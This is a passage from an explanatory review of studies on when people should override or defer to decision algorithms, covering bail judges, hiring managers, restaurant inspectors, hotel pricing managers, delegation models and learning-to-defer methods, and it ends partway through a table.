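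The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience didn't predict which group a judge was in, so choosing judges by seniority would not have improved decisions here. Sex, race, political affiliation, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor didn't predict it either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and this was the only biographical detail that predicted a judge's group.

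The difference between higher-skill and lower-skill judges seems to come from private information, meaning anything the judges noticed that the algorithm did not have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm had. The predictions reflected the judges' usual habits but not their private information, and they were almost equally accurate for the two groups as release decisions. Private information was helping the higher-skill judges, since their actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, whereas the lower-skill judges' actual decisions were worse than predicted.

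The reports show some of the lower-skill judges' mistakes. These judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were easier on defendants for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though that was a good predictor. They also reacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the higher-skill judges hardly changed theirs.

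In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to demand money bail, and less on demographic facts such as race. They also made more use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision. If treatment or supervision itself keeps people out of trouble, some of the better judges' success came from improving the outcome rather than predicting it. An organisation would value that just as much, but an algorithm that could recommend treatment might match it.

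### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge who cares about something besides misconduct could look unskilled in this comparison even while making the decisions he or she intended. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but people don't always follow their instructions, so Angelova and colleagues checked three other explanations.

The results were similar when the outcome was only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crime. When each kind of misconduct was weighted by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. This suggests that the judges didn't do worse just because they cared more about serious crime than about missed court dates.

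A trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness can't explain the judges' poor results. About a third of the judges did produce smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

Judges may also have favoured certain kinds of defendant for reasons the law doesn't recognise, such as youth. A judge who did this might look bad overall but still rank defendants well within each kind. When Angelova and colleagues grouped defendants by race, age, education and severity of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. This is the least conclusive of the checks because it can't detect sympathy for circumstances that nobody recorded, such as a sick parent at home.

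The method would be much less convincing where decision-makers have several legitimate aims. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues chose to study bail for this reason in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). A 2017 draft of the paper contrasts bail with sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even if a formula predicts reoffending better than a sentencing judge does, the judge's sentences aren't necessarily wrong.

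### Judges in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues addressed the problem of selective labels with fewer assumptions about people in jail. Their data included 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City after arrests between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the main outcome was failure to appear.

If an algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show what that person did, and therefore what jail would have prevented. If it would release someone whom the judge jailed, the outcome is unknown. The 2017 draft therefore starts with the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9% of defendants, and only simulates additional detentions. The next fifth of judges, who saw similar defendants, detained 6.6 percentage points more of them and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Detaining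 the same additional number of the lenient judges' released defendants, in descending order of predicted risk, would have cut failures by 20.1%. Detaining only 2.8 points more this way would have matched the stricter judges' 9.9% reduction.

The stricter judges could have found all their extra detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The rest had lower predicted risk, and the judges jailed them while releasing others who were more likely to abscond. The comparison assumes that lenient judges are not especially good at spotting bad risks that the records don't show.

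Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated letting the algorithm make every decision. In the published version, this cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These are the study's best-known results, but they depend on the stronger assumption that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

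The judges in the New York study never saw the algorithm (they had a six-item checklist), so the study measures whether they or the algorithm predicted better, but not how well they would override it. One finding is still relevant to overrides. The draft describes a model, like the one in the later study, that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the records. Releasing defendants in the order that model gave would have worked much better than what the judges actually did. As a group, then, New York's judges were like the lower-skill group in the mid-Atlantic city, because the things they noticed beyond the records made their decisions worse. This average could easily hide a minority who used such things well.

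It is less clear how many New York judges were at fault. In a later paper reported by Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher figures from elsewhere.

### Hiring managers' exceptions

Most organisations don't have dozens of judges assigned to cases at random, but many employers keep the kind of records used in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015). The paper covers 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. The firms mainly wanted workers who stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the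 first few weeks were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

To measure overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair in which a manager hired the lower-rated applicant and not the higher-rated one. They divided this by the largest number of such pairs possible in that applicant pool. Suppose three greens and two lower-rated yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was chosen over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The division matters because a manager with few green applicants has to hire some yellows, and that shouldn't be mistaken for ignoring the ratings.

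The average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose tenures were 6–7% shorter, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

Selective labels are a problem here too, since nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But some green applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same place in a later month. They stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though this estimate is too imprecise to mean much alone. The result for reds was clearer. Green and yellow applicants who were passed over for a red applicant and hired later stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red applicant did. Any employer with a waiting list can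 make this comparison.

Managers who made more exceptions did not get higher output per hour, which Hoffman and colleagues had for about a quarter of the hires. This suggests they were not giving up length of service to get more productive workers. A more serious concern is that the data show hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, but it remains a correlation among managers who chose how often to override.

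In these firms, hiring managers who overrode more often did worse, whereas in the bail court the override rate didn't distinguish good judges from bad ones. An organisation can't assume either pattern applies to its own reviewers. The hiring managers also had little chance to improve, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

### The supervisor who never finds out

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which a careful supervisor may never work out whether an algorithm is better than their own judgment, however many cases they watch it handle.

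In the model, a doctor decides whether to biopsy each patient. The doctor and a machine each assess the patient, and the doctor doesn't know which of them is more accurate. A biopsy shows which assessment was right. Without one, the doctor doesn't find out, and so doesn't revise his or her opinion of the machine.

In an invented example of what goes wrong, 20% of patients have the disease. A better machine would detect 90% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients, while a worse one would detect 70% and wrongly flag 30%. The machine is in fact the better kind, and the doctor trusts it enough to biopsy every patient it flags and no others. Of 100 patients, it flags 18 who are ill and 8 who are healthy.

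Each correct flag is slightly more likely from a better machine, so it multiplies the odds that the machine is better by $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.29. Each false alarm is three times as likely from a worse machine, so it divides the odds by 3. The 18 correct flags multiply the odds by about 92, but the 8 false alarms divide them by 6,561. After 100 patients, the doctor is much less confident in the machine, even though it has performed exactly as a good one should.

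The doctor never checks the patients who had no biopsy, so their results are missing from the evidence. The machine correctly cleared 72 of them, and each would have raised the odds by the same factor of 1.29. Together they would easily have reversed the conclusion, even after counting the 2 cases the machine missed.

In general, while the doctor follows the machine, the average change per patient in the logarithm of the odds is

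$$p\,\alpha\,\log\frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_W} + (1-p)\,\phi\,\log\frac{\phi_B}{\phi_W}$$

Here $p$ is the share of patients who are ill, $\alpha$ is the machine's detection rate and $\phi$ is its false-alarm rate. The subscripts $B$ and $W$ mark the better and the worse machine. The first term is positive and the second is negative, so the false-alarm term dominates when the disease is rare. With the numbers above, trust in a better machine declines whenever fewer than about 33% of patients are ill.

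Once trust in the machine has fallen far enough, the doctor goes back to relying on their own opinion. The biopsies then include both patients the machine flagged and patients it cleared, so the doctor sees it succeed in both groups and trust recovers. The doctor then follows the machine again, and trust declines again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever.

The doctor can make the opposite mistake when a condition is common. If more than about 65% of patients in this example are ill, even the worse machine is right so often when it flags someone that the doctor may come to trust it permanently.

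A doctor who always acted on their own opinion, and only recorded the machine's recommendation, would eventually reach the right answer. This doctor would also check only some of the patients, but the machine's output wouldn't influence which ones. An organisation therefore shouldn't let the algorithm it is evaluating determine which cases get checked. The model is theoretical and leaves out a good deal, such as colleagues who compare notes. But its central condition, that people learn the truth only when they act, is common in medicine, fraud control and inspection work.

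### Tests an organisation can run

The most direct remedy is a *random audit*. The organisation picks cases at random, regardless of what the algorithm or the reviewer concluded, and finds out the truth about all of them. For a content moderator or a document reviewer, this may only require a careful second look. For a lender, it means making some loans it would otherwise refuse, which costs money, so the lender might limit the audit to small loans.

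Comparing the reviewer and the algorithm only where they disagree requires far fewer cases. In the bail example, the judge's rate was 16% and the algorithm's 14%. If the judge decided one random group and the algorithm another, reliably detecting that difference would take about 5,000 released defendants in each group. Among the people they disagreed about, the rates were 28% and 12%, so about 95 outcomes on each side would be enough. (Both sample sizes assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.) The organisation can decide some of the disagreements at random and record what happens. Random choice is easier to defend in these cases because each option has the support of either the reviewer or the algorithm. Jailing people at random would still be wrong, so a court would have to limit itself to randomly releasing some of the people whom only one side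 wanted to detain.

An organisation that already assigns cases by rota may not need a lottery. It can compare strict and lenient reviewers, as the bail studies did, as long as nobody steers difficult cases to particular reviewers.

Another useful step is to *record the reviewer's view before showing the algorithm's*. Otherwise, when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the reviewer reached the same conclusion independently or just accepted the algorithm's. Suppose an audit finds 50 cases in which the algorithm was wrong. The reviewer's first view was right in 30 of them, but the final decision was right in only 18. The reviewer could have caught 60% of the errors but caught only 36%, because he or she gave up a correct view in 12 cases after seeing the algorithm's. If the first view had also been right in only 18, the problem would be a lack of knowledge, and changing how the reviewer sees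 the recommendation would not fix it. Asking for two decisions takes extra time, so a random sample of cases will usually have to do.

There is also a statistical test for whether people know anything that isn't in the algorithm's data. Alur and colleagues proposed it in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). It works on past cases and doesn't require anybody to change a decision:

1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or nearly so. An algorithm that uses only those inputs has to treat both cases in a pair alike.
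2. Count how accurate the expert's predictions were across all the pairs.
3. Swap the expert's two predictions within each pair at random, and count again. Repeat this many times.
4. If the real predictions were more accurate than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert was using something that the inputs don't contain.

Only pairs in which both the expert's predictions and the outcomes differed can affect the result. Among 100 such pairs, an expert with no additional information would predict about 50 correctly, and would get 62 or more right only about 1% of the time.

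The test has limits. If the paired cases are only roughly alike, the expert may be responding to a recorded difference that a better algorithm could also use. The outcome must be known for both cases in a pair, so selective labels can also be a problem here. And an expert can pass while making worse decisions than the algorithm. Alur and colleagues found an example among emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, yet the score was arguably more accurate. Such a result gives the hospital good reason to find out what the doctors are noticing, but does not yet justify letting them overrule the score.

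## Choosing who has the final say

When a person and an algorithm disagree, an organisation has to decide which one prevails. Evidence on past overrides helps with that decision, but the decision also changes how the person behaves. People who have the final say may consider a case more carefully, and they may also use their authority to pursue their own aims.

### Four ways to assign authority

If *the person decides with advice*, they can use everything they know. This suits work where people often have important private information. Giving them the final say needn't do much harm. For example, investors who had to approve each of their robo-adviser's trades lost very little by it. But the person's biases, workload and private aims affect every case.

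If *the algorithm decides unless someone vetoes it*, work never waits for a person, so this arrangement suits large numbers of small decisions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe such a system at Zalando, a large European online retailer, where algorithms price most products while managers watch and can step in.

If *the person may overrule a limited number of times*, they have to choose the disagreements that matter most. The limit reduces the harm a poor reviewer can do, but it also restricts a good one. Overrides can also run out when many are needed. If a factory closure makes fifty forecasts wrong at once, a buyer with ten overrides can correct only ten of them.

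If *the algorithm decides alone*, the organisation saves the whole cost of review. This makes sense where people have little to add, but absurd outputs can go unnoticed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe two cases. In one, automatic pricing raised the price of a textbook to $23 million. In the other, it priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Fixed upper and lower limits would have caught both errors without a person having to approve every price.

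Organisations can also combine these arrangements. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) mentions pricing companies whose algorithms make changes on their own within an agreed range but need a person's approval outside it.

The best arrangement may also differ between workers. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field experiment by Krakowski and colleagues with the sales force of a pharmaceutical company. They varied salespeople's procedures, training, incentives and authority over decisions made with an AI tool. Fitting these to each person's way of thinking improved performance, but without that fit the tool could make performance worse. This is weak evidence about authority itself, because authority was only one of the four things they varied.

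### What the person knows and what the person wants

Economists treat the choice of who has the final say as a problem of delegation. The organisation can act on what it knows, or it can hand the decision to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out when handing over a yes-or-no decision benefits the organisation. One of the paper's examples is a child-protection worker who investigates too few reports because investigations are a burden.

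Suppose the county wants to investigate whenever the chance of harm is above 30%, but the worker would investigate only above 50%. The algorithm puts a report at 40%, and the worker can then read the family's file. If the file will move the estimate to either 10% or 70%, the county should leave the decision to the worker, who will drop the report at 10% and investigate at 70%, as the county would. If the file can only move the estimate to 20% or 45%, the worker will drop the report either way. The county would then do better to ignore the file and investigate based on the algorithm's estimate.

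Xu proves that, in general, delegation improves decisions only if the person's information could lead them to either answer and the organisation would agree with whichever answer they reach if it had the same information. Requiring a person to decide every case can therefore make decisions worse than having no person at all. If the algorithm rates a report at 95% and nothing in the file could bring that below 50%, the worker can't improve the decision, which is one reason to let the algorithm's confidence influence who decides. Xu assumes that the organisation knows how biased and how well informed the person is, but a real county would have to estimate both.

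An INSEAD working paper, *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, expresses the same trade-off as a formula for two-tier services, where front-line staff handle simple requests and refer harder ones to more expensive experts. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, give the example of BlackBeltHelp, a company whose agents and chatbots answer queries for universities and pass some on to the universities' own staff. Either the agent or an algorithm could decide which queries to pass on.

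The agent has soft information that the algorithm lacks, such as how confused a caller sounds. Nobody else can verify it, so no contract can fully ensure that the agent uses it properly. An agent might refer too many callers to save effort, or too few if a bonus depends on settling calls. By leaving the decision to the agent, the organisation gets the soft information and the distortion together, and by giving it to the algorithm, the organisation loses both. When there is little soft information, the algorithm should do the routing if

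$$|a| > \sqrt{v}$$

Here $a$ is the distortion from the agent's own aims, and $v$ is the variance of what only the agent can see. If $v = 0.04$, then $\sqrt{v} = 0.2$, so an agent with a distortion of 0.1 should keep the decision, and one with a distortion of 0.3 should lose it to the algorithm.

The rule follows from a rough argument. Suppose a case should go to the expert if its difficulty is above some cut-off, and that misrouting a case does more harm the further its difficulty is from the cut-off. An agent whose cut-off is off by $a$ misroutes every case in a band of width $a$. The average harm per case in that band is also proportional to $a$, so the total harm is proportional to $a^2$. The algorithm uses the right cut-off but misjudges each case's difficulty by the amount of the soft information, which is typically about $\sqrt{v}$. By the same reasoning, its total harm is proportional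 to $v$. Here $v$ is 0.04, which is more than the first agent's $a^2$ of 0.01 but less than the second agent's 0.09.

With more soft information, the condition becomes $|a| > c(v)\sqrt{v}$, where $c(v)$ accounts for any difference between the two arrangements in how many cases lie near the cut-off. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping* finds that more soft information can reduce the harm from the agent's distortion while increasing the algorithm's errors. The reduction in harm is plausible because soft information spreads the cases out, leaving fewer near the cut-off, where a distortion matters. The finding may help explain why people still route cases in very uncertain work.

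Estimating $a$ and $v$ is the hard part. If experts audit a random sample of cases and find that an agent's mistakes mostly run in one direction, that suggests a distortion and its rough size. The same audit shows how much cases that look identical to the algorithm vary in difficulty. But the agent won't see some of that variation either, so the audit gives only an upper limit for $v$.

One compromise is to have an algorithm screen cases first, sending the plainly difficult ones straight to the expert and the rest to the agent. According to *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, this helps when agents refer too few cases but not when they refer too many. This is probably because the screen can only add referrals. It sends the expert some hard cases that an agent would have kept, but it leaves the easy ones with the agent, who can still refer them unnecessarily. To prevent that, the algorithm would have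 to be able to refuse referrals, and it would then also refuse some that the agent made for good reasons the algorithm couldn't detect.

### Inspectors who could depart from a ranking

Distortions can arise without self-interest. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, studied a pilot in the inspections department of a large American city, where food inspectors could depart from an algorithm's ranking of restaurants. Inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area twice a year but reached only about 40% of them, so their choice of restaurants mattered a good deal.

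Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues describe the pilot in a 2022 draft of the paper. Each inspector first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city added the top choices of two algorithms, shuffled the list, and asked the inspector to work down it. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. The city told inspectors that the additions came from data but not that an algorithm had picked them, so a dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain what happened next.

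Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of those that only one algorithm had ranked there and 29% of those that only the other had. Yet the algorithms' picks were dirtier, averaging about 5 violation points more than the 6.8 points of restaurants that only the inspectors had picked. The city scores each violation from 1 point for a minor defect to 5 for a serious risk of food poisoning. The algorithm that simply averaged past violations did about as well as the machine-learning model, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

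These figures give a rough idea of how much less the inspectors found because they were free to choose which restaurants to visit. Among restaurants that only one method had picked, they found about 8.1 points per visit. If they had visited their own picks and the algorithms' picks at equal rates, they would have found about 8.9, and if they had visited only the algorithms' picks, about 11.8. Both estimates assume that the restaurants they skipped were like the ones they visited. If the inspectors were good at skipping cleaner restaurants, the loss was smaller.

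The inspectors might have passed up some violations to serve the department's other aims. They usually said the algorithms ignored travelling distance, but there was often an algorithm-ranked restaurant closer than the one they went to next. They also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue, popular or seriously unhygienic restaurants. The draft offers weak evidence that they followed rules of thumb, such as favouring older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. In the published version, Kim and colleagues conclude that the inspectors departed from the ranking partly to serve other aims, but did not achieve better results overall.

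All 55 inspections departments that Kim and colleagues interviewed gave their inspectors considerable authority. The pilot suggests that this leads to worse results, but the city never made the list compulsory, so nobody knows how well a compulsory list would have worked. A department could require inspectors to take half their visits from the list and let them choose the other half. It would still use some of their local knowledge and would soon learn which half found more violations.

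### Authority and effort

People often have to work to find things out, and they will work less if their findings are unlikely to affect the decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

An organisation is choosing among several projects. The best one for the organisation is worth $B$ to it and $\beta b$ to the person. The person's favourite is a different project, worth $b$ to them but only $\alpha B$ to the organisation. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0 and 1, and values near 1 mean the two sides want nearly the same thing. Choosing blindly is so risky that anyone who can't tell the projects apart does nothing, which is worth 0.

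The AI finds out which project is which with probability $E$, and the person does so with probability $e$, which they can raise by working harder. Whoever has authority chooses the project they prefer if they have found the facts, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion, if there is one. The person keeps working until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. What it brings in depends on who decides:

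$$\text{person decides: } (1-E\beta)\,b \qquad\qquad \text{AI decides: } (1-E)\,b$$

If the AI decides, the person's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability $1-E$. If the person decides, their findings always matter, but they lose less by finding nothing because the AI may still suggest something they quite like. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, the person works at least as hard with authority as without it. Athey and colleagues warn that people may "fall asleep at the wheel" if the AI is given authority.

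In this example, $B = 100$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, and effort costs the person $e^2/2$, so $e$ equals the marginal benefit above. The table shows how hard the person works and the organisation's expected gain.

| Chance the AI finds the facts | Effort if the person decides | Value if the person decides | Effort if the AI decides | Value if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
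| 0% (no AI) | 1.00 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 72.5 | 0.50 | 70 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 76.5 | 0.30 | 77.2 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 84.5 | 0.10 | 90.8 |

When the AI finds the facts half the time, the person should decide, because the extra effort they make when they have the final say is worth more than the AI's closer alignment with the organisation's aims. When it finds them 70% of the time, the AI should decide, even though the person then does much less work. The value columns also show that at either rate the organisation is worse off than with no AI, whoever decides, because the person's effort falls by more than the AI can make up for.

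That result depends on the person's effort responding strongly to the AI's quality, as it does with this cost function. Athey and colleagues find that a better AI always helps if effort responds weakly enough, or if the person's aims are far enough from the organisation's that their effort was never worth much.

The model leads to four kinds of AI. A "replacement AI" is good enough to decide by itself, and an "augmentation AI" advises a person whose effort hardly falls as the AI improves. An "unreliable AI" has authority, but the organisation deliberately keeps it less capable than it could be so that people stay alert. An "antagonistic AI" advises a person who has authority, but makes suggestions that the person particularly dislikes, so that they work harder to avoid needing them. The model leaves out rewards for effort and checks on it, which most organisations would sensibly try before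 deliberately making their AI worse.

Garcia and colleagues studied hotel managers who had full authority over prices and still made little effort. Nine hotels in Europe, most at holiday resorts, paid a company for an algorithm that recommended a price for each type of room on each date. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, type in their own price, or do nothing. The hotels are family-run, and pricing takes up only a small part of a manager's week.

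Managers usually left the price alone when the recommendation changed. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about every 7 days, and the actual price about every 35. When managers did change a price, they set it to exactly the recommended price 84% of the time in the main sample, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. This suggests a risk for companies that ask for human approval only outside a set range, because people would have to approve the largest changes, and these managers were especially likely to copy those.

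Garcia and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the algorithm set prices directly. Compared with never changing prices, the managers' decisions reduced the loss from suboptimal pricing by only 1–2%, while full automation would have reduced it by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often.

Another 10% would come from no longer exaggerating the recommendations. The company advertises its clients' revenue growth, so it wants managers to act, and a manager is more likely to act on a large recommended change than on a small one. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommended changes were exaggerated by about 20% on average. Managers seem to have allowed for this, because when they set a price by hand they moved it by only about 0.72% for every 1% the algorithm recommended. If the algorithm set prices itself, the company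 would have no reason to exaggerate.

The estimates also suggest that managers could have had very precise private information if they had stopped to think about each price. So the problem was the effort of using their knowledge, and Xu's condition could fail here even with a knowledgeable manager who wanted exactly what the hotel wanted. These results come from simulations of a fitted model, since no hotel switched to automatic pricing, and Garcia and colleagues inferred the exaggeration without seeing the algorithm. But the gap between 7 days and 35 is in the raw data, and it accounts for most of the result. A hotel could capture much of the gain by letting recommendations take effect unless the manager objects.

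### A limited number of overrides

In some jobs, overrides are limited even if no one planned it. A caseworker may be allowed to place a homeless family in better housing than the rules suggest, but only while there are vacancies. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model how someone should use a fixed number of overrides when cases arrive one after another.

In each period the person sees how much they would gain by departing from the default, and the gain is often zero. Using an override now means not having it later. The best policy is to override if the gain is at least

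$$\mathcal{T}_{\tau,k} = V(\tau-1,k) - V(\tau-1,k-1)$$

where $V(\tau,k)$ is the total value the person can expect with $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left. The threshold is simply what one more override would be worth from the next period onwards.

For example, suppose a person can override the algorithm once in two periods. Each period has a 50% chance of bringing an opportunity to use the override well, with an average gain of 10. Saving the override for the second period is then worth half of 10, or 5, so the person should use it in the first period only if it gains at least 5. In the second period they should take any gain, because an override left unused at the end is worthless.

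The average gain sets this threshold, but how often the person acts depends on how the gains are distributed. If every useful override gains 10, the person should always take the first one. If instead nine in ten useful overrides gain 2 and one in ten gains 82, the average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, so the person should pass up nine in ten of the early opportunities.

The difference grows over a longer period. With 20 periods and one override left, the threshold in the first case is just under 10, and the person still takes the first opportunity. In the second case it is about 51, because one of the large gains will probably turn up before the end. Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often people should override depends only on the shape of the distribution of gains. Doubling every gain doubles the threshold, so the right times to override stay the same.

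If the valuable overrides in a job are rare and decisive, like broken legs, an unused budget isn't a sign of idleness. Budgets that expire every month encourage people to use their remaining overrides on small gains that they may have misjudged. The model avoids this problem by assuming that people see each gain exactly. A budget can't make anyone better at choosing, and giving everyone the same budget would also restrain people like the roughly 10% of bail judges who Angelova and colleagues found improved on the algorithm.

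Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. There was no algorithm to override at the time, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on the caseworkers' placements and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction.

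Caseworkers' overrides varied with recent vacancies. For each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of caseworkers moving someone down from transitional housing to a shelter fell by about 5%. The odds of moving someone up rose by about 2%, though that estimate is less certain. This fits the model, in which an override has less of a downside when there is a vacancy, but it also fits the simpler idea that people are more generous when more housing is available.

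The odds that caseworkers departed from the predicted placement were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. Departures were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in several later months. The model predicts that departures will cluster early like this when gains are fairly uniform. But households in worse difficulty may wait over the weekend for a Monday decision, and that alone could produce the Monday pattern.

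The records don't include the gains from overrides, so they can't show whether the overrides did any good. In the model, the default gives housing to the household in greatest need, and a gain comes from an override that gives it to a household that would benefit more. If the city wants to put the neediest first, some of the overrides that count as good judgement in the model are cases of a caseworker replacing the city's aim with a different one.

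## Choosing which cases a person reviews

In Xu's example, a child-protection worker can't improve a decision if nothing in the family's file could change it. Who should decide may therefore vary from case to case, even within one job. Deferral allows for this, but it needs a rule for choosing which cases go to a person.

### Sending the cases the algorithm is unsure about

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and passing a case to a person counts as a fixed loss of $c$, the algorithm should decide whenever its confidence is at least $1-c$. With $c = 0.1$, it keeps the cases where its confidence is at least 90%. Online platforms moderate content in roughly this way. An algorithm filters out what is obviously unacceptable, and human moderators look at the rest.

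The rule works only if the algorithm's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that events it rates 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Raw scores often aren't calibrated, but an organisation with records of past outcomes can usually correct them by grouping past cases with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of the group in which the event occurred.

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for how accurate the person is. If a photograph is too blurred for the algorithm to classify, the moderator may not be able to classify it either, and then the review takes time without improving the decision. An algorithm can also be confident about a case in which a person would have helped. If it has no data on the professor's broken leg, it will predict with high confidence that the professor is going to the cinema, and it won't send the case for review.

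### Learning where the person does better

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to take the person's strengths into account. It has a classifier $h$, which predicts the answer, and a rejector $r$, which chooses who decides. The algorithm decides when $r(x)=0$ and the person decides when $r(x)=1$. The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

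$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=0}+\ell_{\exp}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=1}\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the recorded facts of a case, $y$ is the true answer and $m$ is the person's decision. The loss from the algorithm's answer is $\ell$, and the loss from the person's is $\ell_{\exp}$, which can include the cost of asking them. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each case counts only the loss from whoever decides it. The system should minimise the average loss of the final decisions.

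If every mistake costs 1 and asking the person costs $c(x)$, the best rule is to defer when

$$P(m=y\mid x)-c(x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side is the person's chance of being right on cases like this one, minus the cost of asking. The right side is the algorithm's chance of being right. Suppose the algorithm is 92% sure about a scan, radiologists are right about 97% of similar scans, and asking one costs 0.02. The system should defer to a radiologist, because 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, which is more than 0.92. If the algorithm is 60% sure about another scan and radiologists are right about 58% of similar scans, the algorithm should decide. A rule that defers whenever the algorithm is less than 90% sure would make the wrong choice in both cases.

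The rejector can't see the person's private information, but it can learn from the recorded facts where the person tends to be right. To train it, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each training case, the loss is

$$-\log p_y-\mathbb{1}_{m=y}\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where $p_y$ and $p_{\text{defer}}$ are the weights the model puts on the true answer and on deferring. The model always gains by putting weight on the true answer, and it also gains by putting weight on deferring when the person was right. They prove that the best possible model under this loss follows the optimal rule (without the cost of asking).

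Training requires the recorded facts, the true answer and the person's decision for each past case. Many organisations lack the person's decision for easy cases because the algorithm handled them alone. Selective labels can also leave gaps in the true answers. An organisation may therefore need its reviewers to decide a random sample of all its cases, including some that seem too easy to be worth their time.

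Mozannar and Sontag show that building the best possible classifier, estimating the person's accuracy separately and comparing the two can fail when the classifier is simple. In their example, the person classifies a majority group perfectly, and no single straight line can classify both the majority and the minority correctly, so a classifier trained alone does badly on both groups. Training the classifier and rejector together lets the classifier concentrate on the minority while the rejector sends the majority to the person. The classifier then can't replace the person on majority cases, so an organisation that trains this way needs a plan for days when the reviewers are away.

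The method also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy on a given case is fixed. In practice, it may depend on what the reviewer knows about the algorithm's output and about which cases the system sends.

### What a person adds at each level of confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) deals with this by measuring how well people decide after seeing the AI's output. The method is for yes-or-no questions, but the paper explains how to extend it to questions with more possible answers.

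Let $x$ be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. A system that automates the case says yes if $x$ is above 0.5 and no if it is below, so it is right with probability $\max(x,1-x)$. Let $V(x)$ be the chance that a person who has seen $x$ gets the case right. The system should send the case to a person when

$$V(x)-\max(x,1-x)>k$$

where $k$ is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. In their main analysis, Agarwal and colleagues leave out the cost of review, so $k$ is 0. The invented values below use $k = 0.05$.

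| AI's probability $x$ | Automation is right | Person is right, $V(x)$ | Gain from the person | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.07 | Automate |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 | Automate |
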